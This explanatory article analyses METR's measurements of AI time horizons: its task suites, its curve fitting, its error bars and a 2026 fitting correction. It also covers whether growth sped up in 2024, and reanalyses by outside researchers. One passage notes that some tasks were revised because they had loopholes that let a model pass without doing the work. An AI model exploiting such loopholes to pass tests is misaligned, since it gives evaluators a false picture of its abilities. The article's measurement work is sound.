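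- Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) contributed 66 single-step tasks of one to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password.

METR paid professionals with about five years of experience on average to attempt the longer tasks. Of their 558 attempts, 286 succeeded. METR's staff made 249 attempts at the SWAA tasks.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed it successfully. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the length is one hour. Researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks that lacked a usable human time. All RE-Bench tasks count as eight hours, and a model passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

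METR ignored failed attempts because contractors often gave up for reasons that would not affect a model, such as wanting to move on to a task that was more likely to pay. But this probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are, since people failed at many of them more often than not. If so, the horizon estimates for recent models are too low and the true trend is somewhat steeper than it appears.

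### From success rates to a time horizon

METR ran each model about eight times on each task. The model worked inside a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and see the results. METR then fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is σ(0), or 50%.

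Suppose an invented model completes 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Reversing σ gives the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 1.2 for the short tasks and −1.2 for the long ones. Four hours is four doublings of 15 minutes, so each doubling lowers the log-odds by 2.4 / 4 = 0.6. With base-2 logarithms, this is β. The log-odds reach zero two doublings above 15 minutes, so h is one hour. The full curve for this model is:

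| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

Its 80% time horizon is 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio for real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

Real results don't lie exactly on such a curve, so METR used logistic regression to find the h and β that best fit all of a model's runs. It weighted each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of similar tasks in its family, so a family of four counts as much as two unrelated tasks. According to METR (2026), the fit also mistakenly included a penalty term until March 2026. Kwa and colleagues had varied the strength of this penalty and found that the trend barely changed.

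A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks that are all about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third and has mixed results on the rest.

### The long-run trend and its error bars

METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. Its March 2025 estimate of the doubling time was 212 days (95% interval 171 to 249), and its revised estimate was 207 days (166 to 240).

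Estimates of individual models' horizons are much less certain. The online critique *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours. The best model in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes, just below that range.

METR calculated the interval for the trend with a hierarchical bootstrap. It randomly drew task families with replacement, then tasks within each chosen family, then runs of each chosen task. It recalculated the horizons and the trend line for each of 10,000 samples and took the middle 95% of the doubling times. Drawing families first matters because a model that fails one task in a family is likely to fail similar ones, and treating those tasks as independent would make the interval too narrow.

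Tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ widely in difficulty for AI. A sample with many easy tasks raises every model's horizon, which affects the level of the trend line more than its slope. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon.

These errors do not cancel completely, because the horizons of the oldest and newest models depend on different tasks. The horizon doubled 10.8 times in the 72 months between GPT-2 (February 2019), which had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), or once every 6.7 months. If the HCAST tasks were so easy that they doubled Claude's measured horizon, GPT-2's would hardly be affected, and the true doubling time would be 7.4 months.

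The bootstrap also keeps the same models in every sample, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty from having only about a dozen models. That uncertainty matters most when judging a break near the end of the series.

### Extending the series back to 2019

METR found the fast trend before the slow one. Co-author David Rein recalled in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), that the first version of the plot, from December 2024, probably used only that year's models and showed a doubling time of four months. A fit to nine models from 2023 and 2024 gave about six months. Kwa and colleagues considered this too little data for a robust forecast, so they wrote the SWAA tasks to measure older models. The task writers did not see how any model performed on these tasks until they had finished writing them.

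The success rates show how the measurement shifts from one set of tasks to the other:

| Model | SWAA tasks | HCAST tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | Not run, counted as 0% |
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% |
| o1 | 100% | 54% |

GPT-2 can't process enough text at once to work in METR's scaffold, so METR assigned it a zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task. This is reasonable, since the much stronger GPT-3 also scored zero on them. Removing the assumed zeros barely changed the results.

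The short tasks are a larger source of uncertainty about the slow baseline. Most SWAA tasks take people 2 to 15 seconds, while most HCAST tasks take more than 4 minutes. GPT-3.5's horizon falls in the gap between them, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

METR also timed the two sets differently. Its SWAA times exclude reading the general instructions, whereas on HCAST tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the recorded time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR's usual timing method would have added seconds or tens of seconds to each SWAA task. An extra ten seconds would raise GPT-2's horizon from two seconds to about twelve and lengthen the doubling time between GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 6.7 months to 8.8. With consistent timing, the early trend could be slower and the speed-up larger.

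Other problems may have made the early trend look too slow. Some SWAA tasks are multiple-choice questions with a 25% chance of a correct guess, which METR's formula doesn't correct for. Lucky guesses raise the measured horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3, although Kwa and colleagues found no meaningful effect on their results. The original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so METR tested later substitutes that OpenAI described as equivalent and plotted them at the original release dates. If the substitutes were better than the originals, the early part of the trend line is too high.

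### How strong the evidence for a break was

Kwa and colleagues compared fits over different periods:

| Models | Tasks | March 2025 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | All | 212 days | 207 days |
| 2023–2025 | HCAST and RE-Bench | 191 days | 172 days |
| 2024 only | HCAST and RE-Bench | About three months | About three months |

The 2023–2025 fit implies a speed-up of 11% in the March version and 20% in the revised one, a difference Kwa and colleagues considered within the margin of error. The 2024 fit implies that the growth rate more than doubled. But the revised paper also gives a doubling time of 143 days for 2024 models on all three sets of tasks, which implies a speed-up of about 45%. The evidence for a large change therefore comes mainly from one year of models and depends on which tasks are in the fit.

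The 2024 speed-up also depends on the starting month. Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, had a horizon of 6.4 minutes, and o1 reached 39 minutes in December, a doubling every 3.5 months. But a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 already had a horizon of 8.6 minutes. Starting there includes the lull at the beginning of 2024 and lengthens the doubling time to 5.9 months.

Much of the growth in 2024 also took place in a range where longer tasks may not be much harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI is nearly flat across tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes.

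In the March version, the two newest models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were above the long-run trend line. METR had spent two to three engineer-weeks improving o1's scaffold, far more than for most models, because o1 seemed to struggle with tools in the standard one. That extra work could explain part of how far o1 was above the line.

In the revised paper, o3 was above the line with a p-value of 0.006, and the result held when METR gave partial credit instead of scoring pass or fail. This is better evidence of a recent speed-up than the earlier two points, but it comes from one model at the end of the series. If an analyst checked a dozen models and reported the most extreme one, a p-value that low would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

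The single line's good fit, with an R² of at least 0.96, doesn't count against a break either. A single straight line still has an R² of 0.99 on an invented series of a dozen models, released on about the same dates as METR's, in which the doubling time falls from seven months to four at the start of 2024. The fit stays close because most of the growth took place before the change.

Kwa and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether the faster trend was noise, and recommended a formal test for a change in slope but did not run one. Rein called fitting separate lines to 10 or 15 points "pretty sketchy".

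### Sensitivity tests

The paper's other checks mostly concern the long-run slope. Kwa and colleagues changed the weights of task families, removed the RE-Bench tasks, added random noise to the human times, and replaced each task's average human time with the best or worst time. They also used estimated training dates instead of release dates. The overall results largely held under these changes. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that removing all tasks with estimated human times also made almost no difference.

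The 80% horizon's doubling time of 204 days is close to the 50% horizon's 207 days. This agreement is weak evidence because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. METR (2026) explained that a model's 80% horizon can even fall when the model improves on tasks it completes only 20% of the time.

The growth rate also did not seem to depend on how "messy" the tasks were. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks for 16 features of real work, such as unclear goals or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks, but between January 2023 and May 2025, their success rate on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier half and the cleaner half.

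The choice of period changed the forecasts much more than any of these checks did. Extrapolating the full trend gave a central date of mid-2029 for a model with a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues at METR calculated that using only models from 2024 and 2025 would bring this date forward by about 2.5 years. They had low confidence in the earlier date because it relied on only seven frontier models.

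### The SWE-bench Verified result

METR repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. For six models from late 2023 to the end of 2024, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, even faster than the 2024 trend on METR's own tasks.

METR had good reason to distrust this figure, because the human times were estimates for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Leaving out those hours makes short tasks look much shorter but has less effect on long ones. METR assigned 3.9 minutes to tasks that annotators had put in the under-15-minute category, but its contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four of them, a geometric mean of 33 minutes. The contractors took 132 minutes on average for two tasks in the one-to-four-hour category, to which METR had assigned 120 minutes.

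The annotators' estimates therefore exaggerate how much longer the long tasks take than the short ones. Moving from the shortest category to the one-to-four-hour category is a gain of 4.9 doublings by their estimates but only two by the contractors' times. If the same distortion applied to the whole trend, correcting it would lengthen the doubling time from 70 days to about 170. Six tasks are too few for a precise correction, but the result is plausible, since a line through the same six models' horizons on METR's own tasks gives about 155 days. The SWE-bench result therefore does not show that growth in 2024 was faster than the growth measured on METR's own tasks.

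### Nine other benchmarks

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the analysis to nine existing benchmarks without running new experiments. If a benchmark had results for individual tasks or difficulty levels, METR estimated h and β much as before. If it had only an overall score, METR assumed that β was 0.6, the average on METR's own tasks, and looked for the horizon that would produce that score.

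| Area | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics and coding | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

For Tesla, METR converted the distance between interventions by human drivers into driving time. It left video benchmarks out of the main comparison because a video's length barely affected how hard the questions were for models.

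The results for science, mathematics and coding suggest that the four-month doubling on METR's tasks since 2024 was not specific to those tasks. They are weaker evidence that growth changed in 2024, because most of these benchmarks have no comparable scores from several years earlier to show whether growth was slower then. For example, the earliest model with a LiveCodeBench score was Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024.

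The assumed value of β can also distort the estimated growth rate. Suppose every task on a benchmark takes people 20 minutes and the best score rises from 10% to 90%. With β at 0.6, the estimated horizon rises from 1.6 minutes to about 250, or 7.3 doublings. If the true β were 1.2, the horizon would rise from 5.6 minutes to 71, half as many doublings, so assuming 0.6 would make growth look twice as fast as it was. METR found that its assumption overestimated growth on LiveCodeBench, where the true β was much higher than 0.6.

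Many of the human times were rough as well. Lead author Thomas Kwa estimated the LiveCodeBench times from his experience practising for job interviews, and timed himself on the questions in one mathematics benchmark. METR also warned that benchmark designers may favour areas where they expect progress soon, which would make AI appear to improve faster than it does in other areas.

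## How changes to METR's task suite altered the trend

METR's first estimate, a doubling every 212 days, relied on a suite with few tasks long enough to challenge the next generation of models. In January 2026, METR replaced that suite, TH1, with a larger one, TH1.1. The doubling time for the full period hardly changed, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Growth since 2023 was therefore 50% faster than the full-period rate under TH1.1, compared with 18% faster under TH1.

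### What METR changed in January 2026

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the removed and revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. Only 102 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 are unchanged from TH1.

| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| SWAA tasks (a few seconds each) | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST tasks (minutes to hours) | 97 | 157 |
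| RE-Bench tasks (machine-learning research) | 7 | 5 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Models measured | 33 | 14 |

The additional long tasks made estimates for the strongest models more precise. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate under TH1 to 2.3 times under TH1.1.

However, the number of long tasks whose length is only an estimate rose from 8 to 26. In a note for METR, a lead author of the original time-horizon paper relayed a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025 if its estimates for long tasks are systematically too high or too low. Only recent models complete many of these tasks, so the error would affect only the end of the series.

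### Doubling times under the two suites

The brackets give 95% intervals where METR published them.

| Models | TH1 | TH1.1 | Yearly growth, TH1 | Yearly growth, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days | 3.6× | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 4.6× | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10× | 17× |

The 197-day figure uses TH1 estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because METR would have had to change its scaffold substantially to rerun these models. Reusing the old estimates matters little for GPT-2 and GPT-3, because their horizons depend on the SWAA tasks and all the tasks METR added came from HCAST. It is more of a concern for GPT-3.5, whose horizon falls between the two sets of tasks.

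The full-period rate stayed the same partly because the GPT-4 models, whose estimates fell, are near the middle of the series. Lowering a point in the middle bends the trend but doesn't change its overall slope much. METR found that a straight line fitted the points slightly less well than before.

TH1.1 isn't an independent replication of the speed-up, since it shares most of its tasks with TH1 and measures many of the same models. TH1 had also already shown tenfold yearly growth for models since 2024. Some readers still took TH1.1 as confirmation. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* noted that the original evidence for faster growth in 2024 had come from only six data points.

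### Why the slope became steeper

METR published estimates under both suites for seven of the models in its comparison:

| Model | Release | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 | November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
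| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The estimates for early models fell and those for later models rose, which made the trend steeper. The slope of a regression through these seven models increases by 0.55 doublings a year when TH1.1 replaces TH1. METR's own fits since 2023 differ by a similar amount, 0.58, so the choice of which models to remeasure probably had little effect.

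About three quarters of the additional growth under TH1.1 comes from the two versions of GPT-4, which lower the trend's starting point in 2023, rather than from higher scores for 2025 models.

Both columns cover the same models, so the differences between them come from the measurement. That includes the loss of more than half the horizon for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and the fall in the doubling time from 165 days to 131. TH1.1 is still evidence about the models, because growth since 2024 is much faster than the full-period rate under either suite, but the size of the speed-up depends on the mix of tasks.

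METR noted that TH1.1's doubling time of 131 days was within the TH1 interval, but said this comparison is too lenient. The interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas 155 of TH1.1's 228 tasks came from TH1, either unchanged or revised. Even so, 131 days is close to the bottom of the TH1 interval, and TH1's doubling time of 165 days is just outside the TH1.1 interval.

METR concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so measured a slightly different trend. It had no rigid rule for selecting tasks, which makes such drift likely whenever it updates the suite. It considered TH1.1 an improvement overall and accepted the change.

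### The effect of the new software

Along with the new tasks, METR replaced Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran three models on the new tasks with both programs, which helps separate the two changes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
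| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

The new tasks account for nearly all of o3's rise and most of GPT-4o's fall. Their effect is even clearer for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Its 35% drop can't be due to Inspect, because METR ran the model on the new tasks with Vivaria before it was retired.

The software may still have affected the slope. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. Switching to Inspect cut GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell only from 289 minutes to 270. The software change alone would shorten the doubling time between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 from 113 days to 102. METR suspected that Vivaria's scaffold, including its prompts, suited GPT-4o and o3 slightly better.

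### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve of success against task length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fit was supposed to maximise the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve matches a model's successes and failures. Instead, it maximised:

10 × log-likelihood − β²

Here β is the steepness of the curve. The last term penalises steep curves, a technique called regularisation, which made every fitted curve too shallow.

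The penalty's effect on the 50% horizon depends on the lengths of the tasks used to test a model. Suppose a strong model's results establish that it succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, but the suite has few tasks long enough to determine the rest of the curve. If β is 0.6, the curve falls to 50% at 9.9 hours. If the penalty reduces β to 0.54, the curve falls to 50% at 11.9 hours.

For a weak model, the same reduction in β makes the estimated horizon too short. If the model's success rate is fixed at 20% on eight-minute tasks, the estimate falls from 97 seconds to 81. Regularisation therefore made the trend look steeper by lowering the early horizons and raising the late ones.

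The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models. A 20% cut undoes about a third of a doubling, or roughly one month of growth at TH1.1's estimated rate since 2024.

METR had published the TH1.1 doubling times about five weeks before the correction, so they include the error. But the error can't explain much of the speed-up. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, TH1.1 gives a doubling time of 116 days. Cutting only Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% lengthens this to 122 days.

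### How other choices affect the newest models

By early 2026, the strongest models were close to the top of the suite, and choices that had once made little difference could change their horizons by hours. METR tested several on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026:

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected fit | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | About 9 hours |
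| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, a better record on short tasks surprisingly gives a shorter horizon. METR's curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very easy task, so a few such failures make the whole curve shallower. Because there are few long tasks to constrain the other end, the shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Several other curve shapes that METR considered reasonable also lowered recent horizons, by up to 35%.

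Noise in task lengths may have exaggerated growth at the end of the series. METR estimated that 80% of its researchers' guesses are within a factor of four of a task's true length, so the tasks listed as longest are likely to be there partly because someone guessed too high. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The adjustment hardly changed 50% horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60% for the newest models.

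METR leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates task lengths. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

The private-task result shows how task composition affects the estimates. Outsiders can read 34 of the 228 tasks, including all five from RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four of the RE-Bench tasks, which ask a model to optimise something, and it also did well on similar tasks elsewhere. METR therefore thought the model's high scores were probably genuine. A few tasks that suited one model raised its horizon by several hours.

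These choices have much less effect on a trend over several years. From the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled every 108 days if Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours, and every 127 days if it was 5 hours 20 minutes. Over the six months after GPT-5, the same two values give doubling times of 104 and 314 days. The newest results are therefore very weak evidence about whether growth has recently changed speed.

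### The 16-hour limit

The longest tasks in TH1.1 take people less than 30 hours. To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs a good number of tasks that the model usually completes and a good number that it usually fails. Once a model completes most of the suite, the estimate depends on a few long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's task horizon. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's task suite was nearly saturated, which made it very hard to tell strong models apart. The top of the interval is more than twice the length of any task in the suite.

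At TH1.1's growth rates, a 12-hour horizon would exceed 16 hours in less than two months. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

The limit also complicates any test for a later break. Excluding models with horizons above 16 hours removes the strongest ones and makes growth look slower than it was. Keeping them puts the least reliable estimates at the end of the series, where they influence the slope most. TH1.1 alone therefore can't show whether horizons kept growing at the same rate after the spring of 2026.

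### TH2 and the 3.6-month doubling

METR released its next task suite, TH2, in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of 3.6 months across TH1.1 and TH2, which is about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year. This rate falls between the TH1.1 rates for models released since 2023 and since 2024.

METR still measured difficulty in human working time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Longer tasks let METR measure models whose abilities exceeded TH1.1's range. They are also the hardest to time, and paying several skilled people to attempt each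 one is expensive.

A trend measured across two suites also depends on whether they give similar horizons for the same model. Suppose horizons double every 3.6 months for three years, which is ten doublings, but the last model is measured on a new suite that gives a horizon twice or half as long as the old suite would. The measured doubling time is then 3.3 or 4.0 months. A mismatch of this size is realistic, because the move from TH1 to TH1.1 more than halved the horizon of one version of GPT-4.

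Over just the last year of that series, the same mismatch would give a doubling time of 2.8 or 5.1 months. The 3.6-month figure is therefore good evidence that fast growth continued over several years, but a change in the growth rate around when METR switched suites would be hard to distinguish from an effect of the switch.

METR's warning that benchmark designers may favour areas where they expect quick progress also applies to its own suites, however large. In the note where it relayed Cunningham's warning, METR wrote that it mostly creates tasks that models can't yet do but may be able to do within one or two years.

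### Tasks that need judgment

For the November update, METR also tested models on work whose success is harder to check. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another exercise, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Results on the design task have still improved. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These ratings don't give a doubling time, because METR's staff judged quality rather than the length of task a model could complete. Matt Putz, a co-author of the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

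How models are trained may explain part of the gap. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as it often can in coding and mathematics. METR's earlier suites consist largely of such tasks. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. A doubling time of 3.6 months on checkable tasks may therefore overstate how quickly models are improving at choosing a research direction, a choice that can take months to evaluate.

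## Independent reanalyses of the time-horizon data

METR publishes most of its results, so outsiders could run the test for a change in slope that Kwa and colleagues had recommended. One reanalysis compared a single trend line with two. Another tested whether doubling the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount at every task length, and a third examined errors in the human times. All of them use METR's tasks and model runs, so they can't show whether the same speed-up would appear on other tasks.

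### Testing one line against two

A LessWrong user plotted the logarithm of time horizon against release date for models that had set a time-horizon record, then fitted one straight line and, separately, two lines that meet. The two-line fit had the lower BIC. To check whether a few models were responsible for this result, the user repeated the comparison a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the points. The two-line fit still did clearly better.

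One commenter objected that this is always possible, because an analyst can use the extra freedom to fit the last point exactly. But BIC penalises that freedom, and the second line had to fit several models, because the estimated break was in spring 2024, before o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5.

Another commenter called BIC arbitrary and preferred to start with explicit odds, such as 4 to 1 in favour of a single line, and update them according to how well each option predicts the data. The two approaches are similar in practice, because half the difference in BIC approximates the logarithm of the factor by which the data change the odds. To overcome starting odds of 4 to 1, two lines need a BIC advantage of about 2.8 points. With fifteen AI models, they would have to cut the squared errors by 42%, compared with 30% under BIC alone.

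Removing points shows whether a result depends on a few models, but not how often a steady trend with random scatter would produce the same result, since every subset contains 80% of the same data. To estimate how often that happens, an analyst would have to simulate many series without a break and run the same search on each, as Hansen did for American GDP.

The forum test also compared only two trend shapes. Jonas Moss (2026) fitted four in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, and all four described the data about equally well. Moss used the models' results on individual tasks, so the fits allowed for uncertainty in each horizon, whereas the forum test treated every horizon as exact. The BIC result is therefore moderate evidence against a constant growth rate and weak evidence for a sudden change.

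### How firmly the data fix the date

A commenter who had worked with piecewise regression in the 1980s and 1990s warned that the position of the joint is often unstable, especially when the two slopes are similar, and bet that it would vary by several months. The subsets with 20% of the points removed gave these dates:

| Percentile | Break date | Approximate calendar date |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 2023.00 | Start of January 2023 |
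| 25th | 2024.14 | Late February 2024 |
| 50th | 2024.31 | Late April 2024 |
| 75th | 2024.35 | Early May 2024 |
| 95th | 2024.36 | Mid-May 2024 |

Half of the estimated break dates fall within an eleven-week span, but one in twenty is at the start of 2023 or earlier, before GPT-4 came out. The true uncertainty is probably larger than this spread, because estimates of simple statistics such as an average vary only about half as much across subsets that omit 20% of the data as they would across new samples.

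The sharp upper limit of 2024.36 probably reflects a single model, GPT-4o, which came out on that date (13 May 2024). GPT-4o was only slightly better on TH1 than the November 2023 version of GPT-4, and the models after it improved quickly, so the two lines tend to meet just before its release. The date therefore depends on a measurement that METR has had trouble making. Its estimate for GPT-4o fell by almost half when METR changed its tasks and software.

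The date matters for explaining the break. A break in April 2024 would come five months before o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

### Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks from 79 families, replacing this straight line between log human time and difficulty with a monotone spline, a flexible curve that can flatten but never fall. METR had suggested a similar curve in January 2026 but kept its simpler formula, partly because it was easier to understand.

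Nguyen and Fithian used the spline in two models. The first otherwise resembles METR's. The second comes from item-response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. This model estimates an ability for each AI and a difficulty for each task, so two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

The second model also accounts for the fact that repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same result. When an AI attempted the same task several times, all attempts succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

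To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian split the task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Both of their models beat a version of METR's formula on all twelve combinations of four accuracy measures and three ways of weighting the tasks. For most individual AIs, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes mainly from the pooled results.

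The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A task that takes a person 20 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

*BRIDGE* (2026), which predicts human task times from AI results, also used item-response theory on METR's tasks. It found that a straight line relating difficulty to log human time explained 81% of the variation. This is consistent with a local flat stretch, because the tasks span almost 17 doublings, from one second to 30 hours, and the flat stretch covers only four.

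The flat stretch mainly affects the estimates for six GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Letting task difficulty differ from human time moved the estimates for some of these models outside their confidence intervals. METR had written in March 2026 that such shifts seemed relatively unlikely. For the strongest models, all three methods gave almost the same curve.

### Whether the flat stretch created the speed-up

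Nguyen and Fithian tested how the time humans take on a task relates to its difficulty. They did not use release dates in their fits or test for a break, and they did not dispute that horizons grow exponentially. Any link between the flat stretch in their curve and the claimed 2024 speed-up is an inference from combining that curve with METR's dates.

Suppose AI ability grows at a steady rate that normally doubles the time horizon every seven months. Going from 2 to 30 minutes is 3.9 doublings and would normally take 27 months. If each doubling in this range needs only a fifth of the usual gain in ability, the same increase would take five and a half months. The horizon would then go back to doubling every seven months.

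On a log plot, this looks like a level shift. Two lines that have to meet would turn it into an apparent speed-up, but growth would slow down again as soon as the best models passed 30 minutes. The actual growth followed a different pattern. These are METR's TH1 estimates:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | In the flat stretch |
| GPT-4 | November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | In the flat stretch |
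| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 minutes | In the flat stretch |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | Above it |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | Above it |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | Above it |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | Above it |

The best models were in the flat stretch by March 2023 and had left it by December 2024. The 2025 models that *tdko's Shortform* lists were all above it, with time horizons from 39 minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 137 minutes for GPT-5.

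From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon grew about sevenfold in 21 months, doubling every 7.3 months. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.5, it again grew about sevenfold, but in less than 12 months, doubling every 4.0 months. Nguyen and Fithian's curve implies that the second gain should have been harder, yet it took little more than half as long. The doubling time also fell in TH1.1, from 174 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

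These calculations depend on a few endpoints. METR put unusual effort into o1's scaffold, and a fitting error made its estimates of recent horizons up to 20% too long. Cutting Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% lengthens the later doubling time from 4.0 months to 4.5, which is still much shorter than the earlier doubling time.

In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. On these estimates, growth was faster in 2025 than in 2024, whereas it would have been faster in 2024 if the flat stretch had caused the speed-up.

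The flat stretch is a bigger problem for the first evidence of a speed-up, METR's doubling time of about three months for 2024. That estimate comes mostly from models in this range, so part of the growth may have required little improvement in ability.

### Why METR's published trend hardly changes

METR's published horizons follow ability more closely than they follow human time. Nguyen and Fithian compared them with the abilities from their item-response model, after multiplying the abilities by one constant and adding another. For frontier models, the two agreed with an R² of 0.996. The published horizons were closer to these abilities than to the horizons from the item-response model.

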